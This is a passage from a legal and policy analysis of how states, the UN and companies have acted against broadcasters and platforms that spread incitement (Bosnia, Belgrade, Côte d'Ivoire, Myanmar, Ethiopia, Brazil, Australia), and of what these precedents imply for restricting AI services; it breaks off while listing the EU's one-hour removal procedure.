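The final dispute was about a press conference that Louise Arbour, the UN tribunal's chief prosecutor, gave in Sarajevo on 26 September. SRT introduced its coverage with a commentary that called the tribunal a political instrument biased against Serbs. It apologised on 30 September and broadcast her remarks in full. The next morning SFOR seized four transmitters. Westendorp's office called the apology "too little too late" in OHR's *NATO Secretary-General and SACEUR at the request of the HR authorised SFOR* (1997). Solana (1997) said in *Statement by the Secretary General,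 Dr. Javier Solana on the SFOR Operation* that the aim was to make the media meet professional norms and support the Dayton agreement.

None of that is an accusation of incitement to kill, although SRT's earlier record was much worse than this one commentary. The seizure also helped one side in a political contest. OHR (1997) reported that evening that the transmitters would now carry programmes from SRT's rival studio in Banja Luka. That studio favoured Biljana Plavšić, the president of Republika Srpska, whom Western governments were backing against Karadžić's faction before an election. Price concludes that the seizure was in a sense about the election and not directly about ethnic conflict. He adds that SRT had no hearing at which to contest the decision and no one to appeal to.

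By 16 October SRT Pale was back on the air, broadcasting from military vehicles. Someone had stripped the equipment from the one major transmitter that SFOR did not hold. NATO sent Commando Solo, the aircraft the Pentagon had kept away from Rwanda, to jam the new signal. An unexplained explosion then destroyed another transmitter that Pale depended on. Supplying eastern Bosnia with the Banja Luka programmes by satellite cost half a million dollars. In November Karadžić's supporters opened another broadcasting centre, which NATO left alone because it did not interfere with Banja Luka's signal. SFOR gave up control of the transmitters in spring 1998, after a new government took office.

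The International Crisis Group counted the operation among the signs of a new resolve that had improved the prospects for peace. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) had criticised NATO in September for handing the Udrigovo transmitter back to Karadžić's side, because this would reduce the airtime promised to independent broadcasters. But it also insisted that local media must remain free to criticise NATO.

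### Belgrade, 1999

At 2.20 a.m. on 23 April 1999, during its war with Yugoslavia over Kosovo, NATO bombed the Belgrade studios of Radio Television of Serbia (RTS), the state broadcaster. Between 10 and 17 people died, according to the committee that later reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. CBS News (2000) reported 16 deaths, all civilians. Yugoslavia had not consented to the air campaign, and the Security Council had not authorised it.

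NATO justified the bombing by saying that the broadcaster's facilities also carried military communications and that attacks on television were part of dismantling the government's propaganda machinery. Two weeks earlier, it had threatened to target the studios unless the broadcaster showed six hours of Western news a day. Amnesty International told NATO on the day of the attack that it could not see how a propaganda role justified the bombing, according to its report *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*

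The tribunal's committee assessed the two justifications separately. Under the laws of war, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Disrupting military communications met that test, but stopping propaganda alone probably did not, because lowering public morale or weakening support for a government is too indirect an advantage. The committee accepted that stopping propaganda had been a secondary aim, did not find the deaths clearly disproportionate and recommended no investigation.

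The committee added that inciting violence, as RTLM had done in Rwanda, "might have justified" destroying RTS, but NATO had not accused the station of this. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre could cite this remark, but it would be a weak authority. The committee was advising a prosecutor about a different kind of station, and the remark concerned targets in a war that had already begun. It did not address whether incitement justifies starting a war.

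The review relied mainly on public documents and tended to accept NATO's statements, although NATO had answered the prosecutor's specific questions only in general terms. Fenrick (2001), in *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia*, observed that NATO appeared to have treated more kinds of object as military targets than was traditional, notably RTS. Relatives of some of the dead sued NATO's European members at the European Court of Human Rights, but in *Banković* (2001) the court refused to hear the case because the victims had not been within those states' jurisdiction.

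RTS reportedly resumed broadcasting within hours. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the alliance had known this would happen and that there was "no single switch to turn off everything".

### Côte d'Ivoire, 2004

In early November 2004 Côte d'Ivoire's government broke a ceasefire by attacking the rebels who held the north, and hate messages increased on state radio and television. On 15 November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1572 under Chapter VII. The Council imposed an arms embargo, demanded that the authorities stop all broadcasts inciting hatred, intolerance and violence, and asked the UN mission in the country to monitor the media more closely. If the parties did not return to the peace process within a month, a committee of Council members could impose travel bans and asset freezes on people who obstructed the process or publicly incited hatred and violence.

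The next day, the UN mission reported that the state stations were now airing peace messages, according to UN News' *UN reports improvement in Côte d'Ivoire conflict with hate messages ending* (2004). The resolution may not have been the only cause, because the UN's adviser on preventing genocide had just warned that the situation could go to the International Criminal Court. Both threats were directed at the people responsible, and neither involved interfering with transmitters.

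Enforcement was slower. UN News' *Security Council threatens Côte d'Ivoire further over ignored peace pledges* reports that in December the committee still had no list of people to sanction. The UN Security Council repeated its demand, this time covering "broadcast, written and other media". Human Rights Watch found that the mission's new monitoring unit had one full-time monitor and two assistants. They had no clear definition of hate speech, and the mission was unsure whether it should block broadcasts. The mission responded through its own radio station, UNOCI FM, which the United Nations (2005) credited with working intensively to counter local media that incited hatred.

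The improvement did not last. In January 2006 militant supporters of the president occupied the state television station and used it to call people onto the streets. The following month the committee imposed its first sanctions on three men, including Charles Blé Goudé, a youth leader who had repeatedly called for violence against UN staff and foreigners.

### A permanent UN unit for hate media

Jamie Metzl, an American foreign-policy writer, coined the term "information intervention" in a 1997 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought Rwanda had shown the need for something between a large military intervention and a symbolic gesture. As Price summarises the proposal, a UN unit would monitor media in countries at risk, broadcast messages of peace and, in extreme cases, jam stations inciting widespread violence. Metzl believed that jamming RTLM and replacing its programmes would have made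 a significant difference.

When NATO prepared to jam broadcasts in Bosnia, press freedom organisations disliked the idea, and Price shares part of their concern. He warns that each time outsiders close a station they dislike, intervention becomes harder to distinguish from censorship, and any government can use the same argument to silence its own critics. Gentler measures can also be partisan. In Bosnia, "peace broadcasting" included forcing stations to carry official statements unedited, and local media that favoured Plavšić were more likely to receive American money. These are good reasons to limit any unit set up for such interventions to acting against incitement to violence, and to let broadcasters contest its decisions. They are much weaker reasons for leaving RTLM alone, since it was telling listeners whom to kill and where to find them.

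Telecommunications law was the other obstacle. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, forbids states to cause harmful interference to one another's radio services. The UN General Assembly had condemned jamming in 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Western stations. Broadcasting reliable news can also break the interference rule. Bosnia's government alleged such a breach when it complained to the ITU about a television network that foreign donors had set up in the country.

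The Pentagon's lawyers overstated this objection. A binding Security Council decision prevails over the ITU's rules, and those rules already let a state cut off private telecommunications that threaten its own security. The objection is a serious difficulty mainly for a third state acting alone. The rule on interference matters little for AI services because it protects radio signals, and blocking a website or suspending a customer's account does not interfere with radio signals.

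### Extending the idea to social media

The UN never created Metzl's unit. De Gregorio and Stremlau (2021) revived the idea in *Information interventions and social media*, after online hatred and disinformation had inflamed violence in conflicts in Asia and Africa. They argue that the doctrine developed for radio and television can guide changes to the law and to the Responsibility to Protect so that international actors can respond when social media helps drive mass atrocities.

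De Gregorio and Stremlau stress that digital companies differ from mass media in how widely they spread content and how far anyone can hold them to account. The difference matters for any intervention. RTLM's founders and presenters chose what to broadcast, and courts later convicted several of them. On a social network, users write the posts and the company's software determines which ones most people see, so an outsider has to decide whether to pursue the user, the company or both.

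The case for intervening is persuasive where a platform is the main channel for incitement and its owner ignores warnings. But it does not establish legal authority to intervene, because the Responsibility to Protect contains no legal powers to extend.

### How far the analogy reaches AI

The broadcasters proved hard to silence. RTS recovered within hours, and SRT Pale in about two weeks. A hosted chatbot is easier to stop than either if its provider cooperates. An open-weight model that exists in thousands of copies is far harder to stop, because there is no equivalent of a list of transmitters to seize.

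What replaces a silenced station also matters. In Bosnia, viewers who lost Pale's programmes received Banja Luka's through some of the same transmitters. People who lose a chatbot will choose their own substitute, which may be worse. If the provider corrects its model instead, the result is closer to what happened in Bosnia, because the audience stays and only the content changes.

Private chatbot conversations are a bigger departure from radio and television. Metzl's plan began with monitoring, which is easy when anyone with a receiver can listen. Price noted in 2000 that monitoring closed or encrypted websites would raise serious questions of privacy and free speech. UN staff could question a chatbot themselves, but its answers would not show what it had told users in the affected state. To find that out, they would need users' accounts or the provider's logs. Outsiders would also struggle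 to answer the messages as UNOCI FM did, because they would not know which rumours people had heard. Monitors can still collect AI-generated videos on public channels, much as they once recorded radio programmes.

The precedents are even weaker when an AI provider is based abroad, because all four broadcasters operated inside the state where violence was happening or feared. A single agreement or mandate could therefore cover both the station and the people at risk. The affected state's consent allows outsiders to help block a foreign AI service on local networks, but not to interfere with servers in the host state.

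The closest parallels are therefore cases where the signal crossed a border. In spring 1992 Serbian forces seized about a dozen transmitters in Bosnia, and more than half the population began receiving Belgrade's television. Bosnian leaders begged American diplomats to jam it, but the United States did not. The 1995 plan for Burundi is a more useful model, in which outsiders supply equipment and training and the affected state does the blocking. This model is unsuitable when that state's own government is behind the incitement.

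The sanctions approach used in Côte d'Ivoire carries over best to AI systems, because sanctions can target people and money regardless of where the servers are. An AI company with foreign customers, bank accounts and executives who travel may have more to lose from sanctions than a militia leader who rarely leaves home. But a sanctions committee may find nothing to target when the operator of an open-weight model is anonymous.

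### Consent, Council authority or neither

Only the measures in Côte d'Ivoire were based directly on a Security Council decision about incitement. They needed no consent from the government and did not interfere with its transmitters.

The Bosnian seizures rested mainly on consent, though that consent was stretched. Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia had agreed at Dayton to let the peace force and the High Representative operate in Bosnia, but foreign governments added the explicit power to suspend media 18 months later, in the Sintra Declaration. Price describes the declaration as a clarification of power after the event. The Security Council had strengthened the legal position by authorising the force under Chapter VII and recognising the High Representative as the final authority on interpreting the civilian part of the settlement, although it had not mentioned closing stations. An acting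 state could rely on a similar arrangement only if the state where it meant to act had agreed to one.

NATO bombed RTS without consent or Security Council authority. The bombing is a poor precedent for acting without them, since the tribunal's committee accepted it as an attack on military communications and doubted that propaganda alone could justify it.

No state intervened against the radio station in Rwanda, so none had to justify doing so. American government lawyers doubted that the United States could lawfully jam a station alone, even during a genocide. Their opinion deserves some weight, but no court has confirmed it, and they were advising an administration that did not want to get involved.

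## What did the removal of accounts by companies establish?

In all four broadcasting cases, governments or the UN decided what to do about the station. When Myanmar's army used Facebook against the Rohingya, the company decided what to do about the posts. It needed no mandate to remove them, because it was enforcing its own rules on its own service, but it acted a year after the main killings.

### Myanmar, 2018 and 2021

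In late August 2018 Facebook (2018) announced that it was removing 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and one Instagram account, which together had almost 12 million followers. It also banned 20 people and organisations, including Myanmar's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and the army's television network. According to Firstpost, Facebook had never before banned a country's military or political leaders. A Facebook spokeswoman said that nobody could appeal.

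Facebook removed most of the pages for deception, not for hate speech. Forty-six had posed as independent news and opinion outlets while promoting the army's messages. Only six belonged to the people and organisations Facebook had banned. In October and December it removed another 438 pages linked to the army, many of which looked like beauty or entertainment pages, including one called "Let's Laugh Casually".

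The 43 pages that the ICJ later considered were among those removed in August. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) describes how investigators linked them. Many shared administrators or posted from the same internet addresses, and the same material sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes.

The army's operations began on 25 August 2017, so these pages stayed up throughout the worst of the violence. Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act". It announced the bans hours after a UN fact-finding mission accused the army of killing with genocidal intent, and cited the mission's findings as a reason. Facebook had to investigate to uncover the disguised pages, but Min Aung Hlaing's account was never hidden, and Facebook could have removed it as soon as it decided to.

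Removing the accounts earlier would probably not have stopped soldiers acting under orders. It might have weakened support among the civilians who joined them, although nobody has measured this effect.

Facebook acted faster after the army seized power on 1 February 2021. It first reduced the reach of army pages that spread misinformation and stopped taking removal requests from Myanmar's government agencies through its usual channels (Facebook 2021). On 24 February it banned the army altogether, along with the state bodies and media under its control. It cited the army's record of atrocities, its repeated breaches of Facebook's rules, new breaches since the coup and the greater danger that online threats would now lead to violence. In December it extended the ban to army-controlled businesses. It did not ban the health and education ministries because they provided essential services.

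The 2021 ban applied to speakers regardless of what they posted, so it was much easier to enforce than a rule about content. It also meant that a private company was deciding which parts of a state could address the public on the country's main online platform.

### Ethiopia, 2020 to 2022

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the regional authorities in Tigray, in the north. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths. When the war began, Meta, then called Facebook, had already seen its platform used to incite violence in Myanmar and knew that Ethiopia was dangerous.

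*An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, by two Meta directors, Ndegwa and Smith (2021), reports that the company had placed Ethiopia in its highest risk category two years earlier. It also reports that Meta acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech there between May and October 2021, and detected about 98 per cent of them before any user complained. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because it leaves out everything that Meta missed.

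Other evidence suggests that Meta missed a great deal. Its staff could review content in four of Ethiopia's 85 languages, though these were the most widely spoken and the most important in the conflict. In an internal document from 2021, Meta called the risk of violence "dire" and scored its own capacity to deal with inciting content in Ethiopia at zero out of three. Global Witness, a campaign group, submitted 12 test advertisements containing hate speech, most of it copied from posts that Facebook had already removed, and Facebook approved them all. Meta conceded that it should have rejected them, and Global Witness cancelled them before anyone could see them.

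Facebook posts may have contributed to the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor. The posts gave his name, photograph and workplace, and accused him of links with the Tigrayan forces. His son, who is now suing Meta in Kenya, repeatedly reported them. A few weeks later, on 3 November 2021, attackers killed the professor outside his home. The timing does not prove that the killers had seen the posts, but reporting systems exist to catch posts of this kind.

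Meta also treated Ethiopia's government more leniently than Myanmar's army. The bans that Ndegwa and Smith describe applied to armed groups outside the government, such as the rebel Oromo Liberation Army. TechCentral's *Facebook removes Ethiopia PM’s post for inciting violence* (2021) reports that in November 2021 Meta removed a post in which the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, urged citizens to use "any type of weapon" against the advancing Tigrayan forces. But his July 2021 post, which called those forces "weeds" and a "cancer", was still visible in October 2023.

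Meta had reason to treat the two governments differently. UN investigators had named Min Aung Hlaing and his army as responsible for atrocities, while Abiy was describing an armed enemy in the middle of a war. Meta has less excuse for how it handled a network that its own staff had found calling for violence and recruiting for a militia. In March 2021 the staff recommended removing all of the network's accounts, but the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, found every one still active months later.

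Meta did face some review from its Oversight Board, a panel it created to judge disputed removals. In December 2021, the Board ruled against a post alleging that Tigrayan civilians had helped to commit atrocities. Meta removed the post but rejected the Board's reasoning, objecting in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Discussing the Situation* (2021) that the Board was holding ordinary people to a journalist's standard of verification, which could silence witnesses to real massacres. That is a good objection, because unverified reports may be the only warning people get.

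The Oversight Board's other request was for an independent assessment of Meta's effect on human rights in Ethiopia, to be finished within six months and published in full. Meta gave a much weaker response to this one, agreeing only to consider whether an assessment was feasible. Amnesty International found no sign of one by October 2023. Meta disputes Amnesty's findings but declined to comment in detail because of the litigation.

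### Why the removals created no law

Facebook acted in both countries under its terms of service. A state that wanted to close a foreign AI service could not cite these decisions as legal precedents. Customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, comes from the general practice of states, followed in the belief that the law requires or permits it. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that the conduct of companies and other private actors does not count as such practice. Facebook also did not claim that international law obliged it to act.

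The removals still matter legally, in a more modest way, because they showed that a company can cut off a commander or a covert network without cutting off the country. A host state with a duty to prevent genocide can therefore no longer plausibly argue that no such means exists. But if that state orders a removal, the removal may legally count as the state's own act and would then be subject to the rules on what states may do to one another.

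### What happened to the deleted posts

Facebook kept copies of what it removed, but the public could no longer see the material. The Gambia wanted it for its case against Myanmar at the ICJ. In June 2020 The Gambia asked a federal court in Washington to order Facebook to hand over posts, private messages and the records of its internal investigation. The request relied on a statute that allows American courts to gather evidence for foreign and international tribunals. Facebook replied that the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law from 1986, barred it from disclosing what its users had written.

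The magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, largely sided with The Gambia in September 2021. As Just Security explains, he held that the Act did not protect content that a company had taken down for breaking its rules. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, quotes him as writing that withholding the content "would foreclose a reckoning at the ICJ".

The first judge's ruling on private content lasted ten weeks. The dispute was over whether Facebook was storing the deleted material as a "backup", which the Act protects. The Gambia argued that a copy cannot be a backup once the original has gone. In *Republic of The Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (Boasberg, 2021), the district judge who reviewed the order rejected this argument. He reasoned that a company could otherwise close users' accounts, which Facebook does "without government supervision", and then give their messages to anyone. The ruling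 frustrated a genocide case, but the judge's concern was sound, since the same loophole would have exposed dissidents as well as generals.

The Gambia then argued that foreign officials and people who had broken Facebook's rules were not "users" under the Act. The judge rejected this argument too, in *Republic of the Gambia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Boasberg, 2022). Facebook had meanwhile agreed to produce the public posts. The two sides settled part of the remaining dispute in January 2023 and closed the case that August, according to Mealey's *Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar's Acts Of Genocide* (2023).

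The dispute therefore took three years. That was tolerable in a case that the ICJ did not hear in full until January 2026, but such a slow process would be useless to a state seeking an urgent order during a crisis.

UN investigators had much more success by asking Facebook for material. By December 2021 it had given them about 1.5 million pages, which Meta (2023) describes as voluntary disclosure. Outsiders could not have seen the shared administrators and internet addresses that linked the Facebook pages, and the ICJ later treated the network as evidence of Myanmar's genocidal intent. The Gambia never obtained a ruling that gave it access to the private messages, which might have shown what the people running the pages intended. Its separate incitement claim failed on that point.

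The problem could be worse with AI because most of what a chatbot produces is private. If American courts treat chatbot conversations like Facebook messages, nearly all of the evidence would be hard for a foreign state to obtain. A provider that closes an account during a crisis should at least preserve the logs, as Facebook did in 2018.

### Account bans by AI providers

AI providers now police their services in a similar way. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That total includes networks running scams and hacking as well as covert influence campaigns. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of influence campaigns' use of its Gemini models.

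Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that nine of them were influence operations, which originated in places ranging from Russia and Iran to South Asia and Africa. Some groups created hundreds of social media accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and used them to push a single political view for a week. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts involved in each case and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate.

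A social network can detect such a campaign only once the posts are circulating. An AI provider receives the requests that come before the posts, and Anthropic says it may notice a campaign "while the operation is still being built". Some users even describe their plans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how investigators used the tactics one user had shared with ChatGPT to find matching activity online, aimed at Chinese dissidents and critics around the world. A provider could therefore stop some incitement before anyone read it, which Facebook could not easily do in Myanmar. The drawback is that the company has to monitor what its customers write in private.

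The published totals do not show how many of these campaigns, if any, incited violence during a conflict. Two that OpenAI publicised in the summer of 2026 had other aims. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to influence American arguments about AI. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a self-styled expert institute. Providers could make their reports far more useful for preventing atrocities by counting calls to violence separately and naming the country at risk.

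Account bans are also easy to get around. OpenAI found that a banned operation, probably Russian, had returned to ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

Account bans cannot stop people from using open-weight models, because someone who runs a downloaded copy has no account for the developer to close. A propagandist whom OpenAI bans can switch to one of these models. It may be slightly weaker, but short hateful posts do not require the best model available. Bans also do not help when the chatbot is at fault rather than its users.

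### How far to rely on companies

A willing company can act within hours in every country where it operates, without waiting for a UN vote or having to prove incitement. Refusing to serve a customer does not breach any state's sovereignty, because the rule against intervention binds states, not companies.

That freedom is also why it is worrying to let companies police public speech. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, points out that Facebook's rules allow it to remove some speech that international law protects. WDBO's report on the AI bans quotes the objection that such choices involve "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Few people will object to silencing an army that was committing genocide, but a company could use the same power, with no appeal, against a government or rebel movement it had misjudged.

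The usual standard for judging companies' conduct is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They create no binding obligations. Under them, companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses, look for the risks their business creates, act on what they find and check whether the action worked. Companies should take extra care in conflicts. Facebook cited the principles when it banned Myanmar's army in 2021.

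Under the Principles, the effort a company makes should depend on how severe the harm could be, not on how many customers it has. Meta's record in Ethiopia looks worst by this standard. Ethiopia was a small market, where fewer than one in ten people used Facebook, but Meta itself rated the danger there as extreme. Companies were similarly unprepared for the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, according to Shah in *The Consequences of Inaction*. Users called Armenians "dogs" and "rats" on several large platforms. Shah concludes that the companies' executives bore no criminal liability, because they had not personally endorsed the posts, but that by 2018 the companies should have known which measures would help. An AI provider has just as little commercial reason to test its chatbot in Tigrinya, where a fault could do far more harm than in English.

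The Principles also call for a working complaints process. Human Rights Myanmar tested Facebook's process between August 2025 and July 2026, using 232 posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international law. More than half disappeared within a month without the group reporting them. It reported the remaining 100, and Facebook accepted three of the reports. After appeals, Facebook removed or restricted a few more, but over a third of the original posts stayed up. Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the complaint, which suggests that some complaints may have expired unread, although the group could not confirm this.

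The sample was not representative, and very few of the posts openly called for violence. But the result is poor for a country where Facebook had promised to do better. Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would cut back its proactive moderation worldwide. Human Rights Myanmar could not show that this caused the failures it found, but the announcement does show how easily a company can withdraw protection it gave voluntarily.

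US courts have offered victims little help against Meta. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim by two Rohingya plaintiffs, holding that the Communications Decency Act protected the company (Bloomberg Law, *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence*, 2026). That law shields online services from liability for what other people post. It applies less clearly to an AI provider, whose own model generates the text.

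The first warning should therefore go to the company, but the matter should not rest there if the company ignores it. The Guiding Principles expect governments to intervene, especially where companies operate in conflicts. Human Rights Myanmar wants states to make these checks compulsory and to force platforms to publish enforcement figures for each country. Meta publishes only global totals, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is neglecting another country as it neglected Ethiopia.

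## What have states' orders against foreign platforms and AI services established?

When a company ignores a warning, a government can try to compel it to act. States have done this to foreign broadcasters and social networks for years, and to chatbot companies since 2023. They can usually cut off most users on their own territory. Orders meant to apply beyond that territory tend to work only if the company has something to lose in the issuing country. The United States, home to most of the companies, has also begun to punish foreign officials over such orders.

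### Blocking at home

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council of the EU, in which member governments sit, banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban covered "any content" from six broadcasters, distributed "by any means", according to the media-law blog Inforrm (2022). Internet providers, video platforms, and cable and satellite companies therefore had to drop them. RT's French channel sued, but the General Court of the European Union rejected all its complaints, including those about free expression and the right to be heard (*Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2022).

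The court applied a version of the three-part test for limits on free expression. The ban met it partly because it was temporary and reversible. The Law and Public Policy Center (2022) notes that RT France could also still carry out research and interviews in the EU and broadcast outside it. IEU Monitoring reports that the Council did not have to hear the channel first, because doing so could have made the measures ineffective. The judges also cited Article 20(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. They read it as covering repeated statements in support of an illegal war already under way, particularly from an outlet that the aggressor controls.

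A government could make a similar argument under Article 20(2), on incitement to violence, if a state committing atrocities ran a chatbot to justify them. The argument would be much weaker against a private company with a faulty model, because Russia's funding and control of RT were central to the court's reasoning.

Inforrm considers the judgment a "deeply-problematic" application of free-speech principles. One difficulty is that the ban covers everything RT broadcasts, propaganda or not. Another is that it has not been very temporary. The Council originally set the ban to expire on 31 July 2022, and the court ruled only four days before that, even though the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022) describes the ruling as the Grand Chamber's first under an expedited procedure. The Council then extended the ban, as Elvinger Hoss' *EU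 General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis* (2022) notes.

Brazil blocked X, Elon Musk's social network, to force it to obey earlier court orders. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had told X to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and in August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office. Brazilian law requires such companies to keep a legal representative in the country, so on 30 August Moraes suspended X nationwide, cutting off more than 20 million users. He threatened to fine people 50,000 reais a day for reaching X through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to cover X's fines.

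X gave in and suspended the accounts, named a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million), and Moraes let it return on 8 October. Brazil's suspension of X worked because X did not want to lose a large market. Tigray could not have exerted the same pressure, nor could most states where atrocities are likely. The fines for VPN users and the freeze on a separate company's accounts are poor precedents because they applied to parties that had not broken the original orders.

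Sri Lanka came closer than the EU or Brazil to restricting platforms in order to stop a massacre. In March 2018, mobs in the Kandy district attacked Muslim homes, shops and mosques. The government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Viber for about a week because it believed that hate speech on these services was fuelling the violence. Facebook later apologised for the misuse of its platform. The government had a good reason to act, but the block was far too broad. It stopped frightened people from reaching their relatives, and anyone with a VPN could still post.

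Before Kenya's 2022 election, tests showed that Facebook would approve advertisements calling for ethnic violence. The state commission responsible for combating ethnic hatred then gave the company seven days to deal with incitement or face suspension. Ministers quickly overruled the commission and promised to keep the platform open.

### Orders with worldwide effect

The first worldwide orders arose from disputes unrelated to violence. Equustek, a small Canadian technology company, accused a former distributor of copying its products. The distributor left British Columbia but kept selling online, and Google removed the distributor's pages only from its Canadian search results. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove them worldwide. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would be useless because most sales were made abroad,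 that Google could easily comply, and that nobody had shown that compliance would break another country's law.

Google then asked a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The judge held that the Communications Decency Act, which later shielded Meta from the Rohingya plaintiffs, barred such enforcement. A Canadian judge nevertheless left the order in place in 2018, because the American ruling did not forbid Google to obey it. Each decision was enforceable only in its own country, so Google had to decide whether keeping its business in Canada was worth complying with the order.

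An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf", along with copies of it. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's highest court held that the directive on electronic commerce did not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, provided that the order respected international law. The court did not say when international law would allow such an order.

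Australia's case is the most useful of the three because it concerned violence and the judge explained in detail what was wrong with a global order. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video spread online. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's internet regulator, told X to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts containing the video. X agreed to block them in Australia, but the commissioner wanted X to hide them from everyone because Australians with VPNs could still see them.

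In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide posts of a video from users worldwide. He accepted that the Australian law aimed to protect everyone physically in Australia, including people with VPNs, and that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts. But he did not think Parliament had meant to let the regulator decide what people throughout the world could see. Parliament would have had to say so clearly. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and the video was also available elsewhere. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

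This was a preliminary ruling about the wording of one statute, so it does not establish that international law forbids global orders. But Kennett wrote that what X may show users in a particular country is ordinarily a matter for "that country's government". That objection would apply if a third state, to protect people in the affected state, ordered a provider to cut off its chatbot there. It would not apply if the affected state's government had asked for the order, but a government that is behind the incitement will not ask.

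Before granting an urgent order with global effect, Kennett would also have wanted strong prospects of success at trial, strong evidence that harm was likely and good reason to think that the order would work. A credible warning of mass killing would help show that harm was likely. An order against a hosted chatbot might work better than one against a video that anyone could repost, although a determined user could switch to another model.

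### Killings in Ethiopia and a court in Kenya

The Kenyan case against Meta goes further, because the judges must decide whether a Kenyan court can hear a claim about an American company's part in killings in Ethiopia. Abrham Meareg, whose father was shot after being named in Facebook posts, filed it in December 2022. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, joined him. They argue that Facebook's algorithms promoted incitement during the Tigray war and that Meta failed to remove it.

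According to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, their demands include that Facebook show viral hateful content to fewer people and hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages. They also want a restitution fund for victims, which allAfrica's *Kenya* puts at $2.4 billion.

In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta asked the High Court of Kenya to dismiss the petition, arguing that it had no employees in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not apply abroad and that Facebook's terms of service sent disputes to courts in California. Justice Mugambi rejected these arguments on 3 April 2025. The petition concerned what content moderators based in Kenya had done or failed to do, and he held that the court could consider the effect of their work on human rights beyond the country's borders.

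Mugambi's ruling settled less than some of the reaction to it suggested. He let the case proceed without deciding whether Meta had violated anyone's rights. He sent it to a bench of at least three judges, with questions that included the court's jurisdiction over digital decisions made in Kenya that affect rights elsewhere. Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025).

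*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the parties were still arguing about evidence, with a hearing on Meta's objections to new material set for 12 November 2026. It also reports that the truce in Tigray had collapsed, so the case, which concerns incitement during the last war, may still be undecided if another begins. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

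The link to Kenya was also easy for Meta to remove. Sama, the contractor that employed the moderators, stopped the work in March 2023, three months after the petition. A company wanting to avoid Kenyan courts could send such work elsewhere from the start. But Nothias describes an employment case in which a Kenyan judge accepted jurisdiction over Meta partly because it offered its products and sold advertising in Kenya. Companies would find it much harder to avoid jurisdiction on that basis.

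The case could matter for AI providers because they use similar labour. OpenAI hired Sama's workers in Nairobi to label violent and hateful text for ChatGPT's safety filters. If the bench agrees with Mugambi, victims in a neighbouring country might sue over filters that failed, but they would have to show that the work in Kenya was connected to the failure.

### The EU's one-hour removal orders

The European Union has a much faster way to act across borders, though only among its members. Since June 2022, its regulation on terrorist content has let a designated authority in any member state, often the police, send a removal order directly to a hosting company elsewhere in the EU. American companies that offer hosting services in the EU can also receive these orders, because they must have an establishment or a legal representative there.

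The procedure works as follows:

1. If the authority has never sent the company an order before, it explains the procedure at least 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency.
2. It sends the order, with reasons, and copies it to the authority in the member state where the company has its main establishment or representative.
3. The company removes the content or blocks it throughout the EU within one hour of receiving the order, as EU Monitor sets out.
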